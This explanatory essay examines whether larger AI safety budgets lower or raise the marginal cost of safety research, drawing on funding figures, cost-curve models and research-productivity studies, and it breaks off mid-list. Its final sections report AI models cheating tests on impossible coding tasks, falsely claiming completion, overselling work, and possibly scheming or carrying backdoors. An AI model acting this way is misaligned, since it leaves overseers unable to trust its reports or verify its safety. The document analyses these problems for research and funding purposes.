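# Whether scaling AI safety research and evaluation work reduces costs

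## What rising or constant marginal cost means for safety work

AI safety work aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because a system behaves in ways its developers did not want or because someone misuses it. Much of this work is alignment research or evaluation. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. For example, a team might train a language model to admit its mistakes, then look for situations in which it hides them. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do. The simplest are sets of questions that a computer marks within minutes. Others give the system a task that would take a skilled person days, or have auditors probe its behaviour for weeks.

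Funders have put much more money into this work in the past two years, and people disagree about what the next increase will buy. Some expect the cost per result to hold steady or fall, especially now that AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own by running code and using other software) do part of the research. Others expect it to rise, because researchers take the easy, clearly defined problems first and leave the hard ones for later.

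Whether scaling reduces costs matters to anyone setting a budget for safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) restates the textbook rule for precautions in general, which is that the efficient level of care is reached when a little more precaution would cost as much as it benefits society. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate how much money should be diverted from the AI race to safety research, and Gilson (2026) describes his numbers as really big. Any such calculation depends on an assumption about how much safety the extra money buys.

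### Who pays, and what the money buys

AI companies, philanthropic funders and governments pay for safety work. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a 2026 post by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives the clearest first-hand account of a yearly budget. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field), and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Actual spending in 2026 will probably be well below that, because some of the largest commitments are spread over several years. They include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab.

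Other counts define the field differently. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives best guesses for eleven philanthropic funders. These add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is $400 million, based on the grants listed under two of the organisation's public funds. At the low end, a scenario model in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) starts from $220 million for "strict AI safety" in 2025, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone reports for its broader category. All of these sums are much larger than the estimate *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites for 2020, which is around $50 million for work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

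In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers, among other things, how the company divides its computing. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it classified work that served safety and capability equally under capability. It also cautioned, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that computing is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, since some safety research relies more on human expertise.

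Those percentages come without a dollar figure. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share sale left out what the company spends on safety research and described the returns on that spending as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A rough estimate is still possible. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the company's accounts to estimate that at most 27% of this served paying customers. If the rest had all gone to research and the July week were typical, safety computing would have cost about $390 million in six months. Some of the rest served free users and internal needs, so the true sum may well be lower. One company's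 safety computing may still be of the same order as everything Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

Governments fund public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models and supplied part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The sums above exclude that spending and mix commitments with computing bills, so adding them does not give a total for the field.

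The money goes mainly on people, computing and test tasks. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to plan for larger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent. Test tasks are a less obvious expense. Somebody has to write each problem, build the software in which the AI system will attempt it and decide how to score the attempt. For many tasks, skilled people are also paid to try the problem so that their results can be compared with the system's.

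Funding also produces results only after teams use it to do work. In PierreChuzeville's scenario model, the money available each year grows 31-fold between 2025 and 2028, while the amount the field can responsibly use grows only 4.2-fold. These figures are one forum author's assumptions and deserve little weight as a forecast, but they show why "spending" has to mean money that teams have used.

### Fixed, average and marginal cost

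A fixed cost is a cost that a team pays once, however much it produces. Average cost is total cost divided by total output. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of output at the current level of spending. A funder deciding where to spend another million dollars needs the marginal cost, because the decision can't change what has already been spent.

Average and marginal cost can move in opposite directions. Suppose a team spends $1 million on a software tool for running evaluations. The first ten evaluations cost $10,000 each, and the next ten, on harder subjects, cost $20,000 each. After ten evaluations the team has spent $1.1 million, or $110,000 per evaluation. After twenty it has spent $1.3 million, or $65,000 per evaluation. The average cost has fallen by about 40% even though the marginal cost has doubled. The team could truthfully report that scale had made its evaluations cheaper,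 but a funder would be wrong to infer that the next ten would cost less than the last ten.

Safety work does have fixed costs. Trout lists upfront, fixed costs and considerable spillovers (benefits to firms that did not pay for the research) among the reasons AI companies may invest too little in safety research. A tool that one company pays for and every company uses lowers the field's average cost, but the next finding may still cost more than the last.

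Whether marginal cost rises or stays constant depends on the shape of the curve that links spending to output. If x is spending and q is output, an extra dollar adds output equal to the slope of the curve, dq/dx, so the marginal cost is one divided by that slope.

The simplest curve is a straight line, q = kx. Its slope is k everywhere, so the marginal cost is 1/k at every budget.

A second curve is q = kx^b, with b between 0 and 1. Its slope is kbx^(b−1), so the marginal cost is x^(1−b)/(kb), which rises with x. This is called diminishing returns, because each further unit of input adds less output than the one before. If b = 0.5, k = 10 and spending is measured in millions of dollars, one million dollars buys 10 results, four million buys 20 and sixteen million buys 40. Each time the budget quadruples, output and marginal cost both double. The next result costs about $200,000 at the first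 budget, $400,000 at the second and $800,000 at the third. The average cost is half as high at each point ($100,000, $200,000 and $400,000), so a funder who looked at averages would underestimate the price of the next result by half. With b above 1, the same formula describes increasing returns, where marginal cost falls as the budget grows.

The third curve, q = k ln x, is harsher. Here ln is the natural logarithm, the slope is k/x and the marginal cost is x/k, in direct proportion to spending. Going from $10 million to $20 million adds exactly as much output as going from $100 million to $200 million. (The formula makes sense only above some minimum budget, since the logarithm is negative for x below 1.)

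| Curve | Marginal cost | Output when spending quadruples | Marginal cost when spending quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = kx | 1/k | 4 times as much | unchanged |
| q = kx^0.5 | 2x^0.5/k | 2 times as much | 2 times as high |
| q = k ln x | x/k | 1.39k more, from any starting point | 4 times as high |

Coefficient Giving's commitments are set to rise about 2.8-fold between 2025 and 2026. On the straight line, output would also rise 2.8-fold, and each result would cost the same as before. On the square-root curve, output would rise about 1.7-fold, and the next result would cost about 1.7 times as much as before. On the logarithmic curve, the next result would cost 2.8 times as much.

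Nobody has established which curve is right. Gan models a lab that divides its computing among customers, capability research (work on making models more powerful) and safety research. Gan assumes that half of the lab's safety learning comes from studying models it has already released, which requires no dedicated computing, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore raises total learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it raises total learning by half. The square root is a convenient placeholder that Gan did not estimate, and Gan says that fitting the model to outside judgements of risk does not validate it.

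### Four things one might be counting

Much of the disagreement over cost starts with what q measures, which the curves don't specify. The output could be an hour of work by a person or an AI agent, an experiment or test run, a finding or fix that holds up when other people check it, or a reduction in risk, which is what funders ultimately want. The price of each can change differently, as an invented case shows.

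A small team studies how a language model comes to deceive its users. In the first year, people do all the work. In the second year, the team doubles its budget and gives most of the work to AI agents. Each price below is the year's total budget divided by the number of units.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $2 million | $4 million |
| Hours of work | 20,000, at $100 each | 200,000, at $20 each |
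| Experiments | 400, at $5,000 each | 4,000, at $1,000 each |
| Findings that hold up | 10, at $200,000 each | 16, at $250,000 each |
| Reduction in the risk of a serious failure | 1 percentage point, at $2 million | 0.8 points, at $5 million per point |

Hours of work and individual experiments became 80% cheaper, but each finding cost 25% more because it took more than six times as many experiments. The share of experiments that led to a sound finding fell from 2.5% to 0.4%, because the agents ran many variations on questions the team had already partly answered, and some promising results failed when checked. The cost of reducing risk by a given amount rose to two and a half times its old level, since several of the new findings dealt with failures that the first year's fixes already covered.

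If the success rate had fallen only to 1%, a finding would instead have cost $100,000, half the old price. Cheaper experiments lower the cost of a finding whenever the success rate falls by a smaller percentage than the cost of an experiment. People who report only the number of hours or experiments leave out the success rate.

An evaluation makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the result, by fixing the flaw, restricting access or delaying a release. The thousandth test of a model may cost very little and still not affect any decision.

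Whether the marginal cost of reducing risk is constant or rising can depend on the unit used to measure the reduction. Gan measures safety knowledge by the proportion by which it lowers danger, not by publications or evaluation tasks. Each equal step of knowledge halves the remaining danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in a given month starts at 8 in 1,000. Three steps lower it to 4, then 2, then 1. If every step costs the same, the marginal cost of halving the danger is constant. But the steps remove 4, 2 and 1 chances in 1,000, so the cost of removing one chance in 1,000 doubles with each step.

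### Three effects inside "scaling reduces costs"

In its second year, the invented team spent twice as much as in its first and used a new method, in which agents replaced most of the human labour. If it studied the newest model available each year, as safety teams often do, it also faced a more capable system. A claim that "scaling reduces costs" can refer to any of these changes.

Spending more today, with today's methods, prices and models, moves a team along its curve, and the exponent b describes only this effect. Better methods and lower prices, such as a drop in what AI companies charge per token (the fragment of text by which they bill), shift the whole curve, so the same budget buys more than it did a year earlier. More capable models change what the work has to achieve. A fix that was good enough for last year's model may fail on this year's, and a test that was informative may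 stop being so. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. An evaluation team could therefore spend more in 2026 than in 2025, pay less per test, and still know less about the model.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, set out a formula that keeps these effects apart. They model companies that race to build a powerful AI system and divide their computing between performance and safety. A company's level of safety is

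s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where s is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster (if s is 3, the chance of avoiding one is three in four), X is the computing it devotes to safety and p is the performance of its system. The exponent α plays the part of b above: it fixes the returns to spending more on safety while everything else stays put. The factor A measures how productive safety work is. Jensen and colleagues hold it constant, but better methods would raise it over time. The exponent θ describes the moving target. When it is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe, and the same safety computing yields worse odds.

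Maintaining a constant level of safety can thus require a growing budget. With α at 0.5 and θ at 1, a system with twice the performance needs four times as much safety computing to keep the odds the same. A method's alignment burden is the resources it needs to bring a model of a given size to a fixed safety target, and in the formula θ strongly affects how that burden grows.

Performance also requires computing, so Jensen and colleagues consider a company that expands both safety and performance work. They assume that performance grows as computing to the power β. If safety and performance computing both grow by a factor c, safety changes by a factor of c^(α−θβ). In one worked example, α and β are both 0.5. If the company then quadruples both budgets, the odds of safety improve by about 40% when θ is 0.5, stay the same when θ is 1, and fall by half when θ is 2, even though the returns to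 safety research are the same in all three cases. Most of the deterioration in the last case comes from higher performance, but a critic who saw only that result might conclude that safety research had run into sharply diminishing returns.

The formula is also an assumption. Jensen and colleagues chose it because AI performance tends to follow power laws in the amount of computing used, and they note that there is far less research on how safety scales. They point to some safety benchmarks that show a similar pattern, but benchmark scores are only an indirect measure of the odds of avoiding a disaster.

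### The two claims, stated exactly

The constant-cost claim is that, with today's methods, prices and models, doubling spending would nearly double the number of findings that hold up, or the amount of risk removed, across the range of budgets funders are now considering. In the notation above, b is about 1. A more optimistic version puts b above 1, so marginal cost falls. The rising-cost claim is that, under the same conditions, b is well below 1 or the curve is closer to a logarithm, because the remaining work at any moment is harder than the work already done.

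The claims that marginal cost is rising or constant describe the effect of a larger safety budget when methods and systems stay the same, not how costs will change from year to year. Even if b is 0.5, findings could get cheaper over time if methods improve fast enough. The formula from Jensen and colleagues can be used to calculate the improvement required. If safety computing quadruples, with α at 0.5, the marginal cost of safety doubles. If the performance of the systems also doubles, with θ at 1, the marginal cost doubles again. Methods would then have to become four times as productive to keep it constant. If they became eight times as productive, the marginal cost would fall by half, even though it would still rise with the budget for any given methods and systems.

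People can also seem to disagree because they are measuring different units. Someone who says that AI agents have made experiments cheap and someone who says that trustworthy findings are getting more expensive may both be right, as in the invented case. The claims conflict only if they refer to the same output, models and date. A direct test would be to give several teams different budgets for the same problem, with the same tools and the same model to study, and count the findings that outsiders could reproduce. Yearly totals of grants and publications can't replace this test, because spending, methods and models all change from year to year.

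## The argument that the easy tasks run out first

The argument that marginal cost rises because researchers pick the low-hanging fruit first has three premises:

1. Safety tasks differ in what they cost per unit of benefit.
2. Funders and researchers can tell which tasks are cheap, and they do those first.
3. New cheap tasks appear more slowly than the field uses up the old ones.

If all three hold, marginal cost rises with spending.

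If four tasks would each reduce risk by the same amount but cost $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $8 million, a funder who knows the prices does them in that order, and marginal cost doubles with each task. A funder who can't tell the tasks apart picks at random, so the expected price of the next task is always $3.75 million. Both spend $15 million to finish the list, but at every point before that, the informed funder can expect to have reduced risk more for the same spending. Rising marginal cost can therefore be a sign that a field is spending well.

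At any one moment the list of tasks is fixed, so marginal cost rises if some tasks are cheaper than others and funders can tell which. The supply of new cheap tasks determines whether next year's spending has to start at the marginal cost this year's reached.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise that some tasks cost more than others. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes an AI company's options as ranging from cheap ones, such as adding safety measures to a system it means to deploy anyway, to expensive ones, such as giving up training or deploying a model whose risks it can't control. The argument's other two premises are more doubtful.

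### Whether anyone can rank the tasks

Redwood Research examines when AI companies choose safety measures by how much safety each adds for its cost. One such case is a developer who takes the risks seriously but has to hurry because a competitor is a year behind. Another is a company whose safety-minded employees can bargain for changes up to some total cost and choose which ones. In both cases, the company adopts the low-cost, effective measures first.

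The order no longer holds when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. Employees may object to something they haven't thought through, and the company then does whatever calms them at the least cost. Outside assessors concentrate on risks they can explain to their audience. Legislators have to pick countermeasures in advance and favour those that outsiders can verify. Redwood Research thinks these cases may well matter more than the simple bargain between a company and its safety staff. In such cases, a cheap and effective measure can go unused for years, so money spent later may buy more safety than money spent earlier.

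Researchers choosing what to study may not know which problems are easy. AI safety has no settled theory that would let them estimate how hard a problem is or how much solving it would help. The best order for tackling problems also depends on events nobody can foresee. According to a project abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on risks from AI, direct work on safety problems is the better investment if human-level AI will arrive soon, while theory and building up the field's capacity matter more if it is far off. Two funders with different forecasts could therefore rank the same tasks in opposite orders.

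One reply is that even a crude ranking makes marginal cost rise. Suppose the funder in the example knows only which two of the four tasks are cheaper. The expected cost is then $1.5 million for each of the first two tasks and $6 million for each of the others, so it still quadruples. Researchers usually know at least this much, since they can see whether a project will take a month or several years and whether anyone will be able to check the result. Their estimates of benefit are much less reliable, which weakens the ranking but doesn't eliminate it.

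### Blind search also gets more expensive

Researchers can face rising costs even if they cannot rank their ideas. Suppose they try ideas at random, measure how well each one works and keep the best. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the number of standard deviations by which the best idea is expected to exceed the average depends only on the number of attempts. The standard deviation measures how widely the quality of ideas varies around the average.

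| Attempts | Expected quality of the best, in standard deviations above average | Extra attempts per standard deviation gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | about 1,230 |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 takes 90 more attempts and improves the best idea by 0.97 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more and improves it by only 0.73. Each unit of improvement therefore takes about 13 times as many attempts in the second step as in the first. On the logarithmic curve it would take exactly 10 times as many, so returns from this kind of blind search diminish slightly faster. The same diminishing returns apply to AI agents that try many variants and keep the best one, however little each attempt costs.

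New records become rare whatever the distribution of results. After N attempts, the next attempt is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1, so its chance of being the best so far is 1/(N + 1). That chance is one in 11 after ten attempts and one in 1,001 after a thousand. If the first attempt counts as a record, there are on average about three records in the first ten attempts, five in the first hundred, and seven or eight in the first thousand.

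How much a new record adds does depend on the distribution. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, the best of N keeps improving for longer. A Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe such cases. If its exponent is 2, the expected best grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, and the same tenfold step makes a unit of improvement about three times as expensive instead of 13 times. This is one possible justification for the square-root curve from the discussion of marginal cost, though nobody has shown that safety ideas follow this distribution.

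The best-of-N calculation also applies only where one result replaces another. A company that wants a method for detecting deception will use the best one it has, and the second best adds little. Repairs to separate flaws add up, so a team that found a new flaw with every test would face a constant cost per repair. But random tests tend to find the same flaws again. If a model has 100 equally common flaws and each test reveals one at random, the first test always finds a new flaw. Finding another takes two tests on average once the team has found 50 flaws, ten after 90, and 100 when only one is left. The cost stays nearly constant only while the team has found a small fraction of the flaws.

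### Whether new cheap tasks keep appearing

Research also creates new tasks, some of them easy. A team that discovers a new way models mislead their users, for example, gives other teams something to measure, explain and prevent. If each finished task leads to half a new easy task on average, 20 easy tasks will become 40 in all (20, then 10, then 5 and so on). With an average of at least one, the easy tasks may never run out.

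The pace of spending matters too, because new cheap tasks can appear fast enough for one budget but not for a larger one. If a field has 20 cheap tasks in stock and ten more appear each year regardless of what anyone does, it can complete ten a year at the same price indefinitely. If it triples its pace to 30, it uses up the stock and that year's new tasks in the first year, and from then on 20 of its 30 tasks each year are expensive. This matters for AI safety because the field's largest philanthropic funder expects its yearly commitments to almost triple.

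At a small scale, returns may even increase, because researchers in a group can share tools, check each other's results and divide up the problems. Some people who expect returns to diminish overall still think they could increase over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. Total funding for AI safety passed $100 million some time ago, so this possibility now matters mainly for new branches of the field with only a few researchers.

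A more general objection comes from the debate about progress in science and technology. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people get better at finding them, and that over the long run of history the improvement has generally outpaced the difficulty. That would be good news for safety research, but it concerns how costs change over decades, not what a larger budget buys at a given date.

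### Research productivity in other fields

Economists have measured something close to this kind of exhaustion outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares research output with research effort across several industries.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of some outcome, such as crop yields, divided by the number of researchers working to improve it. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. If ideas had not become harder to find, a constant number of researchers would sustain a constant growth rate.

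Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued at about the same pace from 1971 to 2014, but research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept that figure when they published the paper in the *American Economic Review*.

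| Outcome and period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (seed research only) | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 (seed research only) | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from cancer, 1975–2006 (effort counted in clinical trials) | 14-fold | 5-fold |
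| US productivity growth, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

For the US economy, research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the listed companies that Bloom and colleagues examined. But research productivity in cotton rose by 1.3% a year when they counted research on crop protection as well as seeds. In cancer research, it rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell, which led them to suggest that ideas in some areas get easier to find at first. A young field such as AI safety could be in a similar early phase.

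A fast fall in productivity doesn't prove that returns diminish sharply. Bloom and colleagues use the equation

growth rate of A = α · A^(−β) · S

where A is the level reached so far (chip density, for instance), S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder further growth becomes as A rises. They estimate it at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the US economy. Each doubling of chip density therefore raises the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by only about 15%, whereas a doubling of the economy's productivity would raise the number needed for the same growth by a factor of more than ten. Productivity in chip research fell quickly because companies expanded the research so quickly. Safety research could show a similar fall during a funding boom even if its underlying returns were fairly good.

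The equation also leaves out duplicated work, which matters most to a funder choosing between two budgets for next year. Some economists replace S with S^λ, where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. λ plays the same role as b in the curve q = kx^b. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 because economists disagree about its value, and they check that their main results hold at 0.75. They note that duplication and shortages of talent may reduce returns more when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Their evidence is therefore mainly about whether the supply of easy improvements keeps up over decades, and it doesn't show how much less a doubled budget would buy per dollar next year.

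Critics object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Bloom and colleagues count ideas so that a steady flow of them produces steady percentage growth, and they concede that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, show that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity in chips would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues switch units in medicine, where an idea adds years of life rather than a percentage. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on the Bloom paper, also asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

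This criticism also applies to safety, but in the opposite direction. Because chip density rises, counting percentage steps makes progress look harder than counting transistors does. Gan counts halvings of danger, which makes progress look easier than counting absolute reductions would, since danger is falling.

The data have also drawn criticism. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Guzey and colleagues note that this measure fell by about 2% in the US between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The measure evidently reflects recessions and much else besides innovation.

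On chips, the author of the blog Nintil suggests that Intel may simply have become worse at research. If Bloom and colleagues count Intel alone, the fall in productivity is 347-fold. But Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure largely reflects a tiny company becoming a giant. Guzey and colleagues go further and show that four assumptions could turn the 18-fold fall into a twofold rise:

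- Counting only research on semiconductors reduces the increase in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues themselves report.
- Excluding half of the remainder, on the guess that it went into solar cells, sensors and other products, leaves a 4-fold increase.
- If less talented researchers produce a quarter as many ideas each, the increase disappears.
- If older, more bureaucratic companies make ideas twice as hard to produce and use, effective effort has halved.

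Guzey and colleagues use the exercise to show how uncertain the figure is; they don't believe that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. For a funder, the problem remains under the last two assumptions. If a larger budget means hiring less able people or working through slower organisations, the next result costs more even if ideas are as plentiful as ever.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, challenges the argument in a different way, by counting inventions directly. It follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Average patents per unit of research input increased, and the elasticity of patents to research (the percentage by which patents rise when research input rises by 1%) stayed flat or rose. Firms' average growth, adjusted for growth in patents, declined.

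Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives figures from an earlier version of the study. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, but it varies too much for Fort and colleagues to be sure of the increase. Firms also produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar. These are patents whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Yet the average patent's stock market value has fallen, which the article attributes to markets where innovative firms find it harder to win customers from established ones.

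Patents are also an imperfect measure, because firms decide what to file and can split one invention into several applications. And the elasticity could have been steady but below one. If it stayed at 0.7 for 45 years, marginal cost would have risen with spending throughout. Still, the study shows that the cost of a finding and the cost of its final effect can change at different rates. Safety researchers could keep finding flaws at a steady cost while companies acted on fewer of them, for the political reasons that Redwood Research describes.

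### What models of safety spending assume

Several models of safety spending assume diminishing returns without measuring them. Some philanthropic estimates that compare AI safety with preparing for failures of food or electricity supply assume logarithmic returns, up to about $3 billion of spending on the safety of general AI. Under that assumption, the next unit of benefit costs 30 times as much when spending is at $3 billion as when it is at $100 million. With square-root returns, it would cost about 5.5 times as much.

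Jensen and colleagues also make an assumption about how safety responds to computing, and the exponents they choose matter for policy as well as for budgets. In their model, when identical companies compete, a higher price for computing reduces the risk of disaster only if θ is greater than α/β, where θ is the penalty that performance imposes on safety, and α and β are the returns to computing used for safety and for performance. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. If α is 0.25 and β is still 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. With θ at 0.8, a tax on computing would make the companies less safe in the first case and safer in the second, so a government would need to know α to tell which effect the tax would have.

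*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that reduce everyday accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, by collecting more training data. It does not cover catastrophic risks. Each extra example costs the same, but avoidable accidents fall only in proportion to 1/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data and β measures how easily the system learns.

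To see the effect on marginal cost, suppose β is 0.5 and 10,000 examples at $1 each leave 8 avoidable accidents per 1,000 conversations. Getting down to 4 takes 40,000 examples, and 2 takes 160,000. Removing one accident per 1,000 conversations costs $7,500 on the way from 8 to 4 and $60,000 on the way from 4 to 2, eight times as much, even though each example still costs $1. Tsoy bases the formula on learning theory and on research into how models improve with more data, and notes that economists have used the same form for the risk of security breaches.

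Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Tsoy derives their curves from records of what safety teams spent and what they found. The project described by the Future of Life Institute set out to model the marginal value of resources for AI safety, using parameters from existing work, new studies of past predictions and expert judgement. It too built diminishing returns into the model, so its results could at best show how much they matter, not whether they exist.

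## Tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are not

Being able to check a project's result matters more now that AI agents do part of the research. An agent can produce a result for much less than a person would charge, but someone still has to check whether it is right.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this difficulty could defeat the plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents. Their argument depends on a distinction between kinds of research task.

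### Clear criteria and reliable judges

Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, which they take from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task is well specified, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is good.

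A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise if people judge the results well. Hardly anyone could write down exact criteria for recognising a bus in a photograph, yet almost everyone can recognise one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A funder can reduce random mistakes by hiring more reviewers and taking the majority view, but if the reviewers all have the same blind spot, a larger panel will make the same mistake and be more confident in it.

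People often call a task "fuzzy" if its goal is unclear or if nobody can easily check whether the work achieved it. The LessWrong user rohuang, in *Benchmarking real work*, uses the word for tasks that are hard to evaluate for either reason. Safety research includes tasks with one of these problems, both, or neither.

| Task | Criteria for success | How well people can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
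| Raising a model's score on a benchmark | Clear | Easily |
| Writing the code for an experiment | Clear | Easily, for the most part |
| Confirming that a model has no hidden backdoor | Clear | With difficulty |
| Spotting openly deceptive behaviour in a transcript | Unclear | Easily, with today's models |
| Choosing a measurable proxy for alignment | Unclear | With difficulty |
| Combining correlated evidence into an overall safety assessment | Unclear | With difficulty |

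A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. A model either has one or it doesn't, but a reviewer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell by looking, and only someone who knows the trigger can remove the backdoor easily. This task falls outside the definition Bowkis and colleagues use because its criterion is clear, but it can be just as hard to check as tasks that meet the definition.

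Transcripts are currently easy to judge because models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. Code is only partly easy to judge, because an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour also has to decide what to look for, how to set up the situation, how to read an ambiguous reply and what to report. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves its test as "scheming_test.py". The model under test might see that name, which would make the experiment worthless even if the code ran perfectly.

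### How sound research could lead to a wrong assessment

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which today's agents help researchers establish that the next agents are safe to use, and those agents then help to assess their own successors. At each step, the research must produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents are not scheming, so nobody sabotages the research. They also set aside cases where the research fails and everyone knows it. They ask whether researchers could still become confident that a dangerous system is safe.

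They start from the tasks in the last two rows of the table. Researchers can't put a very capable AI system in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests in artificial settings or experiments on models they have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much those results imply about real-world behaviour.

The other hard task is combining the evidence. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new agent is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Another hundred papers based on the theory would not lower that minimum, so even if the cost per paper stayed the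 same, the cost of reducing the remaining risk with such papers would be unlimited.

In a footnote, Bowkis and colleagues mention a third hard task, deciding which lines of research deserve resources. A funder has to rank research this way in order to fund cheap and effective work first.

They argue that capability research has fewer such tasks because its goals are easier to measure. A team trains a model, runs a benchmark, changes the training and tries again. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) describes the difference as a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. A company that wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then real money, and then have it try to raise the value of a whole business. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries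 more financial and legal risk, but the company can survive several failures. Researchers can eventually use benchmark results to answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good.

The most direct test for alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. Safe alternatives, such as asking people whether the research looks good, are much less direct. Griffin leaves open whether researchers can find feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct, and calls this a core question for the whole plan. Neither Griffin nor Bowkis and colleagues count the hard tasks in either field, so the claim that alignment has more of them is based only on reasoning about the nature of the work.

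### Why reviewers might miss the errors

There is direct evidence that AI systems produce flawed work on difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests of two models from April 2026. When coding tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, also from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reports that the AI systems he uses oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger tasks that a program can't easily check.

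But people noticed these errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, so the examples don't show that errors get past careful review. For that they rely on five reasons why mistakes in AI-made research may be harder to spot than mistakes in human research:

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones judges miss.
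- Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers don't know to look for them.
- Copies of an agent share the same training and the same learned parameters, so their errors are more correlated than those of different people.
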